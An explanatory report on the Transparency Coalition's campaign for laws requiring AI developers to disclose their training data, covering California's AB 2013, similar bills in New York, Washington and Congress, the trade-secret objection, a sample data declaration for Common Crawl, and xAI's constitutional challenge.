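# The Transparency Coalition's Case for Disclosing AI Training Data, and Its Critics

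## What is the Transparency Coalition, and what has it published and campaigned for?

The Transparency Coalition is a Seattle nonprofit that campaigns for US state laws on artificial intelligence. Two technology executives, Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha, founded it. It first campaigned for laws requiring AI developers to publish a description of the data they use to train their models. California enacted such a requirement in 2024 with AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

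Training data is the text, images, audio, video and other material from which an AI model learns. A chatbot such as ChatGPT learns language from enormous quantities of writing, and an image generator such as Midjourney learns from pictures. Users never see this material, because the developer keeps it and releases only the trained model or access to it. Developers also have a commercial reason not to disclose it. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) that many of them regard the choice and cleaning of datasets as the "secret recipe" of their models. Almost three months after California's law took effect, an announcement from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) still described information about training data as "generally not available to the public".

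### Founders, structure and money

The coalition began with a conversation by a campfire on Whidbey Island, near Seattle, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Jaisimha told the site of a growing concern about "the sloppy nature of data collection practices" and inflated promises about what algorithms could do. Both founders came from the technology industry. Eleveld served five years as a submarine officer in the US Navy and then ran software and data companies for most of 25 years. He became chief executive of Whitepages in 2016 and led the spin-off of its enterprise unit as Ekata, an identity verification company that Mastercard bought in 2021. Jaisimha has a doctorate in electrical engineering from the University of Washington, worked at Microsoft, Amazon and RealNetworks, and founded Appnique, which applied machine learning to mobile advertising.

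They set the organisation up as a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby freely but whose donors get no tax deduction. It now has two arms, which its *About us* page describes as complementary. The Transparency Coalition itself is a 501(c)(3) charity that does research and public education, and gifts to it are tax-deductible. The Transparency Coalition Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) that lobbies. The division is less clear in practice, since the *Support us* page, which raises money for the charity, lists testimony to legislative committees among the work that donations pay for.

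Little is publicly known about the coalition's funding. Eleveld told GeekWire that he and his wife were providing the seed funding and that the founders were looking for grants from foundations and family offices. The coalition's donation and *About us* pages list no later funders.

The coalition openly takes a side. Its stated principles include putting children's safety first and supporting small businesses and copyright holders, who in its view should decide who uses their data, either by opting in or by selling a licence. Its reference material is extensive and mostly descriptive, but anyone using it is relying on a campaign group.

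### Explainers, guides and counts

Most of the Transparency Coalition's published work is educational. Its *Learn* page collects explainers for legislators, journalists and researchers, written in deliberately non-technical language. They cover topics such as what an AI agent is, what "duty of care" means for a software company, and how synthetic data (training data generated by an AI model) differs from data that people produced. Several are closer to advocacy, including *Why Training Data Is Not a Trade Secret* and an explainer that sets out a Data Declaration, the coalition's own template for describing each dataset behind a model.

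The guides are more practical. One sorts AI lawsuits into copyright claims and claims that AI systems caused harm. Another collects state privacy laws, which differ widely because the United States has no national privacy law. A third links to search tools for checking whether particular books or images have been used as training data, and gives advice on keeping one's own work out. A full-length report, *Privacy Harms in the AI Age* by coalition adviser Leigh Wickell, traces the origins of American privacy law and proposes an update.

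The coalition runs a bill tracker, sorted by state and by issue, and publishes a regular news digest. The digest of 2 May 2025, listed on the coalition's *In the news* page, covered the Take It Down Act's passage through Congress, the progress of California's AI bills in committee, and a Texas Senate hearing on a broad AI governance bill.

In the release for its annual State AI Legislation Report, the Transparency Coalition (2025) counted nearly 600 AI-related bills in 45 states in 2025. By late October, 73 of them, from 27 states, had become law. The 29-page report covers those laws state by state. The coalition also published a 2026 edition and used its data in an article that October.

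Other trackers report very different totals for the same year. A technology policy centre at New York University publishes a yearly count, and its director, Scott Babwah Brennen, gives the figures in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). MultiState, a firm that monitors state legislation, published its count in *2025 State of State AI Policy*, and the Future of Privacy Forum published a third in *The State of State AI* (2025).

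| Count for 2025 | Bills | Became law |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency Coalition | nearly 600 | 73, by late October |
| Babwah Brennen (New York University) | no figure | 159 |
| *2025 State of State AI Policy* (MultiState) | 1,208 | 144 |
| Future of Privacy Forum | 210 | 20, including some awaiting signature |

The coalition's earlier cut-off explains little of this. The university had already counted 121 laws by 1 July 2025, so the two organisations must define an "AI law" differently. The Future of Privacy Forum explicitly uses a narrow definition, counting only measures likely to create direct duties for private companies that develop or deploy AI. The coalition's bill total is close to the 589 private-sector AI bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures found, a figure reported in IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026). The coalition may also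 leave out many bills about governments' own use of AI, though the conference found bills in all 50 states and the coalition in only 45. The coalition's figure is best read as a count of the laws it considers significant, and it would be a mistake to compare its 73 for one year with another tracker's total for the next.

### California's AB 2013

Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, a Democrat from Thousand Oaks, introduced AB 2013 on 31 January 2024, and the governor signed it on 28 September. The law applies to any individual or company that builds a generative AI system, or substantially modifies an existing one, and makes it available to Californians. Goodwin points out that retraining or fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset) can count as substantial modification, so a small firm that adapts another company's model may have to publish too.

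What the developer must post on its website is a "high-level summary" of the datasets it used, here called the training data summary. The statute lists twelve items:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the purpose of the system;
3. how many data points they contain;
4. what types of data points these are, including any labels;
5. whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or lie wholly in the public domain;
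6. whether the developer bought or licensed them;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers with individual identities removed;
9. whether the developer cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and why;
10. the period over which the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
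12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation.

Several of these are yes-or-no questions. Developers may give the number of data points as a general range, or as an estimate if the dataset keeps growing. The list doesn't require them to release the data or name individual works, so an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on a particular novel may learn only that the datasets include copyrighted material.

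The duty applies to systems released or substantially modified since 1 January 2022. ChatGPT was released in November of that year, so the law covers nearly the whole period in which the public has used such chatbots. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems for operating aircraft in the national airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to federal bodies.

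AB 2013 has an obvious gap in enforcement. It sets no penalty or procedure for dealing with a developer who publishes nothing, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) explained to the firm's clients, and it does not name the agency responsible. It also leaves "high-level" undefined, and the same alert questions whether a phrase like "a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. Developers therefore have wide latitude over how much to disclose. Even so, Elon Musk's company xAI thought the law threatening enough to sue California's attorney general over it.

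The coalition contributed to the law's passage, but how much is hard to measure. Eleveld testified for the bill in 2024 before the Assembly's Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which approved it 8 to 1. According to the coalition's account of the hearing, he told the members, "These are not heavy-handed requirements," and warned against repeating the inaction of social media's early years. Jaisimha also testified in the Assembly, saying that people know more about the contents of a pack of gum than about the training data of the most powerful AI systems. The coalition now displays this comparison on its home page, *An independent voice for sensible AI policy*.

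The coalition tells donors that its testimony "opens minds and turns votes", but the record of AB 2013 shows only that Eleveld spoke and a large majority then voted yes. The seven-vote margin gives no sign that his testimony decided the result, and the coalition itself describes him as adding his voice to those of others. Irwin had introduced and carried the bill, which still had to pass both chambers.

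### Spread to other states and to Congress

After California, the coalition turned to other states. By February 2025 it was working with legislators on 11 bills in six states, according to its *Legislative update* (2025), though these covered AI in general, not only training data. In Washington, its home state, lawmakers took up two training data bills, HB 1168 and HB 2503.

New York has come closest to following California. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored its Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency Act (A.6578 in the Assembly and S.6955 in the Senate). The Assembly passed it on 5 May 2026 and the Senate on 4 June, according to The Fashion Law's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Like California's AB 2013, the bill requires a high-level summary on the developer's website, covers much the same list of items, uses the same starting date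 of January 2022, and has exemptions for aviation and defence. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* describes the disclosures as more detailed than California's. The earlier text on the page for the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6578B* (2025) began with a separate section on employee data, which is not in the version that passed.

The bill had not become law by mid-November 2026, the date of the latest available record. The Senate's page listed it as passed by both chambers and showed no delivery to Governor Kathy Hochul, who has until the end of the year to decide. Its supporters may worry about her 20 November veto of a different AI bill, which would have required generative AI platforms to warn users that answers may be inaccurate. Hochul cited a possible conflict with free-speech protections after technology trade groups had lobbied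 on the same ground, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. She objected partly because the warning would attach to artistic and expressive content. Although the pending bill calls for a document on a company's website rather than a notice shown to every user, both bills would compel companies to speak.

Conditions for state AI laws have also become less favourable. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court. Babwah Brennen found that 29 states had enacted AI laws in 2026 by 1 July, compared with 39 by the same point in 2025, and that legislators had shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection.

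Members of Congress have proposed several kinds of disclosure, but none had become law by early December 2026. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), which Jacobs announced in March, is the closest to the coalition's approach. It would direct the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to set standards for what developers of the largest models must publish about their training. A 2023 version expired without passing. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026), companies have asked for federal rules like these so that they can follow one standard instead of several.

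Two other bills specifically serve copyright owners. A bipartisan pair of senators introduced the CLEAR Act in February. It would require developers to file a notice of the copyrighted works in their datasets with the Register of Copyrights before releasing a model. PYMNTS's *Senators Introduce Bill to Require Disclosure of AI* (2026) adds that the filings would go into a public database. The TRAIN Act would instead let an owner who suspects a model was trained on their work obtain the relevant records confidentially by subpoena.

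The newest proposal came on 24 September 2026 from Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes it as a transparency bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure by certain AI companies. Its timing was poor, because efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

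### Labels and audits

The coalition's agenda has grown well beyond training data. It distinguishes the inputs of AI systems from their outputs, and its main demand on outputs is that people should be able to tell when AI made something. It models this demand on another California law of September 2024, the AI Transparency Act, which requires developers to embed detectable markers in the media their systems generate and to offer a tool that reads them. Washington enacted HB 1170, a law on labelling AI output, in March 2026. For that year, CalMatters' *The Transparency Coalition.AI (TCAI)* lists the coalition's appearances in Sacramento at hearings on companion chatbots, digital replicas of people, and AI in mental health care, but none on a training data bill.

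Audits are the coalition's other new field. An outside firm, often called an independent verification organisation, gets access to a developer's internal systems and checks whether the company follows its safety procedures and the law. The coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the laws that three states passed on the subject in 2026. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of developers of frontier models, the most capable ones. California is creating standards for auditors and a state register, and will bar anyone not on the register from conducting an AI audit. Virginia went less far and told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. The coalition says it commented on the wording of the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones.

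The founders planned for auditing from the start. The possible laws they discussed with GeekWire included a mechanism to verify which data had gone into a model. The Illinois audits, by contrast, are part of a law on catastrophic risk, and AB 2013 still has no provision for anyone to check a training data summary against the datasets it describes.

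## Why does the coalition say training data should be disclosed?

The coalition's case for disclosure starts from a programmers' saying, "garbage in, garbage out": a system built from bad material gives bad results. The Transparency Coalition's *Input Safeguards*, an explainer from late 2024, develops this into an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. What an AI system produces depends on its training data.
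2. Buyers, regulators and the people whose data went into the system cannot see that data.
3. They therefore cannot judge the system or hold its maker to account.
4. The law should require developers to disclose the data.

The coalition overstates the first premise when it writes that the usefulness and fairness of outputs depend "entirely" on the data. In its own FAQ, *Is AI training data a trade secret?*, it attributes the ingenuity of AI to how developers build and train their models, often from the same datasets. If the same data can produce different products, something besides data matters. In a June 2024 episode of the podcast From Startup to Exit, *Ensuring Data Transparency for Gen AI models*, Jaisimha made a more careful claim that is enough for the argument, tracing "not all the issues, but many" to training data.

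The second premise has become less accurate since AB 2013 took effect. Goodwin reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted documents in response to the law, but outsiders still see only what a developer chooses to write. *From Scraping to Ethical Sharing* (2026) describes most major developers as opaque about their datasets, and increasingly so over the past few years.

The coalition asks developers to describe their datasets, not release them, so its conclusion follows from the third premise only if a description is enough to judge a system by. The coalition doesn't state this assumption. Eleveld also told California legislators that "all key stakeholders deserve to understand" what goes into a model. Someone who accepts this right to know could support disclosure even if it changed nobody's behaviour. But the coalition also promises practical benefits, which depend on what people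 can do with a description.

### Accountability

Disclosure could put market pressure on developers, because buyers would compare the descriptions of rival products' training data and developers with poor or dubious data would lose sales. The coalition makes the first part of this argument, saying that customers who know nothing about the data "cannot make informed decisions". It assumes that buyers will read the descriptions and that these will predict how well a product works. The California Chamber of Commerce disputed the second assumption, arguing that training on certain data does not guarantee good performance in a particular use. Its letter is quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), the staff analysis of the bill. A buyer worried about performance would probably learn more from trying the product than from reading a description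 of its data.

In *How to Format an AI Training Data Declaration*, the Transparency Coalition concedes that a high-level description is easy to publish, but stresses that when the law requires one, it must also be true. Consumers and competitors could then take a developer who lied to court. This assumes that somebody can detect the lie, although usually only the developer can see the datasets. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls this the "enforcement gap". People reading the description on a website couldn't tell that it was false, though a whistleblower or a lawsuit might expose it.

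A claimant would also need a legal basis. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection expected claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices, because AB 2013 had no enforcement mechanism of its own. In a 2026 commentary on xAI's lawsuit, Sokhansanj noted that nobody had yet enforced AB 2013.

### Safety

The coalition argues that disclosure would make AI safer because outsiders would notice harmful or unreliable data, and developers would then remove it or users would avoid the product. In *A call for AI data transparency* (Gillam, 2024), Jaisimha says that developers feed their models huge amounts of unsorted material, some of it illegal, which makes the models prone to "hallucinations", or false answers and distorted images. Models built on curated data are supposed to produce fewer of these, though the article cites no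 measurement. Jaisimha also assumes that transparency and curation go together, but a developer can accurately describe a bad dataset and keep using it.

The founders' best evidence comes from Ekata, Eleveld's former company. Eleveld told the podcast that when Ekata's fraud scores were wrong in Southeast Asia or Europe, the cause was weaker training data there than in the United States, so the company worked with customers in those regions. Ekata traced faulty outputs to their inputs, but it relied on its own staff, who had full access to the data, and the model was built for one task. A public summary would have given outsiders far less information.

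A better example for disclosure is LAION-5B, a collection of web images that developers have used to train image generators. The Assembly committee's analysis says the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 entries of suspected child sexual abuse material in it. The researchers had to examine the dataset itself and could not have found the material from a description such as "images from the web". But after they published, anyone who knew that a developer had trained a model on LAION-5B could connect the finding to that model. A short description can therefore help safety if it names the dataset.

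The coalition has mostly been concerned with harms that already exist. In 2024 it posted *Focus on AI’s real harms, not end-of-humanity hype*, a brief extract from an opinion piece by Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, a linguist with whom Jaisimha sometimes collaborates. The original, Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, urges policymakers to address wrongful arrests, discrimination and wage theft before any risk of extinction. Hanna and Bender mention disclosure only once, in response to OpenAI's report that its systems could solve problems absent from their training data. They objected that nobody could test this without a description of the data. The post is weak evidence of the coalition's present view, because the coalition added no argument of its own and has since commented on Illinois's audit bill, which concerns catastrophic risk.

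### Privacy and consent

The coalition expects mandatory disclosure to change what personal information developers collect. Eleveld said on the podcast that developers who must declare personal information have to "think hard" about including it, because declaring it may lead to lawsuits. His main example is location history, which can show that someone visited a cancer centre or a mental health clinic. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals and insurers but not a maps app. Eleveld said at a Seattle conference that such information was going into language models, but the Transparency Coalition's *TCAI argues for AI openness and accountability at 2024 Nordic Innovation Summit* (2024) gives no evidence for this claim.

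If a developer discloses only that a dataset contains personal information, people still can't tell whether theirs is in it. The coalition's *TCAI urges adoption of ‘Do Not Train’ data and Training Data Request* proposes further tools for this. Under a "verification request", a developer would have 30 days to tell people whether their content was in the training data. A "deletion request" would require the developer to remove it, but content can't simply be removed from a trained model, so the deletion would take effect only when the developer next retrained. Owners could also label material "Do Not Train" in advance.

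The coalition also wants to forbid developers to train on personal data unless the person has opted in. Most US privacy laws instead let companies proceed until someone objects. The Transparency Coalition's *Why ‘Opt-in’ Consent Is the Best Option* calls individuals the "rightful owners" of their data and proposes adding a question about AI training to the cookie banners that websites already show. That could work for information a site collects from its own visitors, but not for someone mentioned in another person's blog post, who may never visit the site. Opt-in consent would also need its own law, because a disclosure law can reveal that consent is missing but doesn't require it.

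### Copyright and licensing

The coalition expects descriptions of training data to reveal unlicensed copyrighted works, whose owners can then demand payment. Jaisimha testified in March 2025 for California's AB 412, which was meant to let owners ask, "is that material mine?" The Transparency Coalition's *TCAI, SAG-AFTRA back AI Copyright Transparency Act in Sacramento* (2025) describes the bill as building on AB 2013, which suggests that the earlier law does not fully meet that need.

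The coalition largely assumes that licensing will follow disclosure. Its *How licensing models can be used for AI training data* is a few lines pointing to a Variety article, with a prediction that licensing will spread even if AI companies win their copyright cases. Copyright owners would have much less bargaining power if the companies won on fair use, the US doctrine allowing some copying without permission, because they would have no claim to payment for that copying.

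Eleveld also wants licensing because he thinks the expense would limit AI projects in a way that is better for society. Ekata spent $11 million on data, its largest cost after staff, in a year when its revenue was about $67 million. In GeekWire's *Seattle tech leaders launch nonprofit to push for greater transparency*, he predicted that such costs would make AI projects "narrower and smaller", with models for detecting pancreatic cancer, for example, instead of models for answering every question. People who value general-purpose assistants may see this as a drawback.

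### Synthetic data

The coalition wants developers to disclose synthetic data but does not want to restrict it. Its *Transparency and Synthetic Data* points to medical researchers, who use it to make discoveries without exposing patients' records. Jaisimha gave the example of protein-design start-ups, which have to generate training data because they can't find what they need on the web.

The Transparency Coalition worries that training a model on AI output can lower its quality. The model can drift away from reality, an effect known as "model collapse", which the coalition compares to making a photocopy of a photocopy. Disclosing the use of synthetic data would warn users of this possibility. But if a developer disclosed only that it had used synthetic data, users would not know how much it had used or how it had checked the data, and a careful developer's disclosure would look the same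 as a careless one's.

### Why a law

The coalition doesn't expect developers to disclose enough voluntarily. It often cites social media, where in its view policymakers spent 15 years hoping that companies would "do the right thing". Jaisimha told Gillam that AI companies had set up ethics teams and then shrunk or closed them when profits were at stake. The coalition also argues that without a common rule, a developer can hide its use of bad data and undercut competitors who paid for better data.

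Another reason for disclosure is that a duty to publish forces companies to keep a record of their training data. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024) quotes research finding that many companies do not document it even internally, for fear of discovering personal or copyrighted material in the data. The timing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents also suggests that a law can lead companies to disclose information they had not published voluntarily.

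The coalition's favourite business comparison, between its Data Declaration and a SOC 2 report, fits less well. In a SOC 2 report, an outside auditor assesses how a company manages security risks. Companies commonly obtain these reports because their business customers expect them, so SOC 2 is partly an example of disclosure without legislation. The coalition itself writes that a Data Declaration is "not necessarily tied to government oversight". More importantly, the developer fills in the Data Declaration, not an outside auditor. The founders hoped for outside audits of both the quality of the data and whether the developer obtained it legally, but without them a customer has only the developer's word.

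### The Data Declaration, filled in

The template has sixteen fields for each dataset. Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies web pages and releases them in bulk, is a good test case because its archives are public and widely used. The entries below are for a hypothetical developer who trained on one of those archives without buying licences, with figures from Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

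| Field | Entry | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Common Crawl, June 2026 crawl archive | Easy |
| Owner | Common Crawl for the archive; many others for the pages | Contestable |
| Description | Web pages from 33.6 million registered domains | Easy |
| Size | 2.10 billion pages | Easy, but the template sets no unit |
| Category | Web text | Easy |
| Licence type | Fair use claim | Contestable |
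| Licence name | No single licence | No one answer fits |
| Collection period | 2 to 18 June 2026 | Easy |
| Usage period | The developer's training dates | Easy if the developer kept records |
| Contains personal information | Yes | Easy |
| Opt-in obtained | No, for the dataset as a whole | Yes or no hides variation |
| Personal information licence mechanism | None that covers the dataset | The listed options don't fit |
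| Anonymised before training | Depends on the developer | Yes or no fails if partial |
| Contains copyrighted information | Yes | Easy |
| Licence governing copyrighted information | Fair use | Contestable |
| Synthetic data use | Unknown | Yes or no fails |

If a developer names the specific crawl it used, researchers can look up the same archive. Common Crawl gives each crawl an identifier, such as CC-MAIN-2025-47 for the one that Vaughan (2025) announced in *November 2025 Crawl and Web Graphs*. A dataset's size is less informative unless the developer says what was measured. The June 2026 archive is 354.59 tebibytes uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes), but its extracted text takes up only 5.69 tebibytes when compressed.

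The template lists "fair use claim" beside actual licences, but a fair use claim is a legal position that a court may reject, and it doesn't establish that the developer was entitled to use the material. The question about synthetic data is hard because the archive mixes pages written by people with pages written by AI, and nobody has reliably labelled them. A developer could truthfully answer "no" about its own practice and still train on a great deal of AI-generated text.

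The Transparency Coalition says in *AI Transparency For the Greater Good* that its template is the only one "fully compliant" with AB 2013. This is doubtful, because the law requires developers to disclose how the datasets serve the system's purpose, whether they include aggregate consumer information, and how and why the developer cleaned them, and the template has no field for any of these. A developer could put some of this under "description", but the template doesn't prompt them to. Leaving out cleaning matters for Common Crawl, since a developer may train on only a filtered part of an archive.

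In other respects, the template requires more than AB 2013. It covers opt-in consent and anonymisation, and it requires a name, an owner and a numerical size for every dataset. The law allows developers to summarise their datasets together and give a general range for their size. An earlier version of the bill was closer to the template and required a description of "each dataset". The Assembly committee proposed the high-level summary instead because the combined details might let competitors infer exactly which data a developer had used.

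## Would disclosure expose trade secrets or burden developers?

The AI industry's main objection to disclosure laws is the same as the Assembly committee's worry that competitors could work out what data a developer used. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Developers argue that their choice of training data qualifies, and that publishing it would destroy its value.

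### The trade secret argument

xAI told a federal court in January 2026 that developers spend significant time and money looking for good training data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). Developers must also decide how much of each source to use and what to filter out, often by training models on different mixtures and comparing the results. A rival who learned what they chose could skip the failed experiments. In its complaint, quoted in National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026), xAI wrote that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap". It later argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect, as Popular AI reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). If competitors could copy a successful method for free, developers would also have less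 reason to look for new ones.

In its FAQ *Why Training Data Is Not a Trade Secret*, the Transparency Coalition compares datasets to flour, eggs and water, and places the trade secrets in the preparation and "the chef's skill". It adds that developers trained many AI systems on the same few datasets: Common Crawl, WebText2, Books1 and Wikipedia. It answers the objection that nobody makes Coca-Cola publish its recipe by saying that the company prints its ingredients on every can. The coalition also cites publicised licensing deals with the Associated Press, News Corp and the Financial Times as evidence that training data can be valuable without being secret. It believes developers resist disclosure because they may have obtained their data illegally.

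xAI uses the same drink to argue the opposite. In xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a related Supreme Court case, the company put its training data beside Coca-Cola's secret formula as information at risk of forced disclosure. The can itself is a compromise. Its label lists "natural flavors" without naming them, so Coca-Cola discloses the ordinary ingredients and keeps the distinctive ones to itself. A developer allowed to write "public web pages and licensed archives" would be in much the same position, but one required to name every source would not.

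The FAQ conflates two claims, that training data is never a trade secret and that a high-level description of it doesn't reveal trade secrets. The first claim is too broad because, as Sokhansanj explains, trade secret status depends on the facts of each case, and even an ingredient list can qualify. xAI cites a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court protected tobacco companies from having to disclose their products' ingredients.

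The coalition's point about shared datasets is also dated. The four it names were among the training data that OpenAI listed for GPT-3 in 2020. Developers now add licensed archives, conversations with users and synthetic data, which a rival can't simply download. The publicised deals show only that some companies chose to announce some sources. The coalition also counts "weighting the data" as part of the chef's skill in its FAQ, so it seems to accept that the proportions of a data mixture can be secret.

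The claim about high-level descriptions is much stronger. xAI posted one on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued, and said the description revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs without suing. A developer can therefore describe its data in general terms without exposing trade secrets, and the dispute is over how much more California could demand. Some of AB 2013's items go beyond ingredients, since a developer must explain why it cleaned its data and how the datasets serve the system's purpose. The coalition's Data Declaration, with a separate entry for each dataset, would reveal more.

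A law can also let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj notes that SB 53, California's law on the safety of frontier models, does this. AB 2013 has no such provision.

### Two bills in Washington State

Legislators in Washington, the coalition's home state, have tried twice to pass a version of AB 2013. Rep. Clyde Shavers wrote the first bill, HB 1168, with input from the coalition, and introduced the second, HB 2503, the following year. The table compares the amended text of HB 1168, from *House Bill Report HB 1168* (Washington State Legislature, 2025), with the original text of *House Bill 2503* (Washington State Legislature, 2026).

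| | AB 2013 | HB 1168 (2025) | HB 2503 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright, trademark and patent status | Required | Not required | Required |
| Period of data collection | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Enforcement | Not specified | Attorney general; $5,000 a day | State Consumer Protection Act |
| First deadline | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

HB 1168 would have required less disclosure than the California law, but its enforcement was much stronger. Shavers's amendments removed the copyright item, which matters most to authors and artists. A developer who broke the law would have owed $5,000 per day of violation, or about $1.8 million over a year. If the violation could be fixed, the attorney general would have had to give the developer 45 days to fix it before suing.

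Jaisimha testified for HB 1168 in January 2025, alongside Shavers and a speaker from Lake Washington High School. According to legislative staff, who summarised the supporters' testimony as a group, the supporters repeated the coalition's point about shared datasets and called the trade secret objection a "false narrative, driven by fears of liability".

Four trade associations opposed the bill: the Association of Washington Business, the Washington Technology Industry Association, the Washington Retail Association, and TechNet, a national group for technology companies. The staff summary of their testimony lists mostly procedural objections and does not mention trade secrets. The opponents did not want individuals to have the right to sue (a private right of action), asked legislators to wait for the state's AI Task Force, and complained that they had too little time to study the draft.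 Robert Singleton of Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, took neither side. He used the coalition's analogy, comparing training data to a nutrition label, and said "it is not a recipe".

The committee approved the amended bill 8 to 5. The House Appropriations Committee then heard it on 25 February, but the bill died three days later when the committee didn't vote on it before a deadline. In *Tech lobby and a tight budget end bid for Washington State AI* (2025), the Transparency Coalition blames lobbying by Microsoft, Amazon and national trade groups, along with the budget. The attorney general's office had estimated that enforcement would cost $1.6 million in the first two years, $1 million in the next two and $0.5 million in the two after that. Washington's two-year budget was about $70 billion, but the state faced a shortfall of $10 billion to $15 billion. The coalition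 doesn't show how much each cause contributed. Its account suggests a dilemma for campaigners, because the enforcement provision would have given the law force but also cost the state money.

In December 2025, the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force Interim Report* (2025) recommended that developers publish the provenance, quality, quantity and diversity of their datasets, and explain how they process data to reduce errors and bias. This removed the opponents' main reason for waiting, and it went further than HB 1168 by including quality and diversity.

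HB 2503, which followed in January 2026, required developers to comply "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets". This addressed the industry's chief complaint, perhaps too generously, because the bill did not say who would judge whether a detail was really secret. But the original text also made possible the private claims that business groups had opposed a year earlier, because Washington's Consumer Protection Act lets people sue over injuries to their business or property.

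Jon Pincus, who runs a privacy newsletter, testified for the bill in *HB 2503 (AI Training data)*. He raised the abuse images found in LAION-5B and said that nobody has a complete list of the models trained on that dataset. The technology committee approved an amended version of the bill on 28 January. Two days later the bill went to Appropriations, the committee where HB 1168 had died. FastDemocracy's *HB 2503* (2026) lists no action after that, and the bill did not pass.

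### The burden of complying

AB 2013 asks developers to publish a web page, and the burden depends on how much they must find out before writing it. Because the law doesn't define "high-level" and makes its twelve items only a minimum, a cautious company can't be sure when it has disclosed enough. California's attorney general had issued no guidance by January 2026, according to Sokhansanj. A developer can write a vague summary and risk a lawsuit from the state, or write a detailed one and help its competitors. Popular AI reports that the state's Justice Department has requested money to monitor and enforce the law.

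The law also covers older systems that people no longer regularly use, so a developer that kept poor records may have to reconstruct what it trained on several years ago. It has to do that only once, but a new summary is due before each substantial modification. OpenAI reduces the work by describing the data for its systems together.

Large developers have a weak case that disclosure is too burdensome for them. In its complaint, xAI called the burden "onerous and economically devastating." Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, replied in a brief supporting California that xAI had never said what the burden consisted of, had already posted a summary, and had recently been worth $250 billion. The group added that developers already publish much the same information in model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. This last point is doubtful, because the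 same brief cites a Stanford index that ranks training data and computing power as the area where developers are least transparent, so the model cards must leave out a good deal.

Small developers have a stronger objection. Popular AI notes that AB 2013 has no size threshold and no general exemption for models whose weights anyone can download. A five-person company that fine-tunes such a model can describe the data it added, but it may know little about the original training. The law doesn't make clear whether the company must account for a system that someone else built. Both Washington bills were less burdensome for small firms. They covered only those "primarily engaged" in developing or substantially modifying AI systems, and excluded anyone who connected to another company's model without substantially changing it. California could adopt similar limits without exempting the largest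 developers.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It made three constitutional claims:

1. **Taking of property.** The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", in words quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), so forced publication would destroy its property.
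2. **Compelled speech.** The First Amendment protects a right to stay silent as well as a right to speak, and AB 2013 makes companies speak.
3. **Vagueness.** The law doesn't define terms such as "dataset" and "data point", so a company can't know what full compliance requires.

Precedent gives the property claim some support. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property, and whether such a claim succeeds depends largely on whether the owner could reasonably expect to keep the information confidential. Sokhansanj points out that AB 2013's reach back to 2022 helps xAI, because a company that chose its data before the law existed could not have planned for disclosure. California answered that an AI company should have expected more regulation.

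Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI could sue, since the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win any of its three claims, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

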